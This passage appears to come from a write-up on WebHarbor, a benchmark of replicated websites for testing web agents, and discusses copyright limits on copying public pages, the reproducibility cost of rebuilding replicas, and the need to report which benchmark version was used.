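Xie and colleagues point out that public access to a page doesn't give anyone permission to copy or redistribute it. They suggest that future releases could prioritise the construction software and evaluation methods, and include copied sites only where licences allow. This would reduce legal risk but make scores harder to compare, because two teams that ran the same software in different months would get different replicas. The real sites would have changed, and the coding agent would write different code.

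A public set of fixed replicas avoids that problem as long as it stays available. If an owner had a site removed, later agents would be tested on fewer sites. The WebHarbor team also plans to add functions and harder tasks as agents improve, so testers need to report which version they used. The project already records the exact version of the images and databases that goes with each code version.
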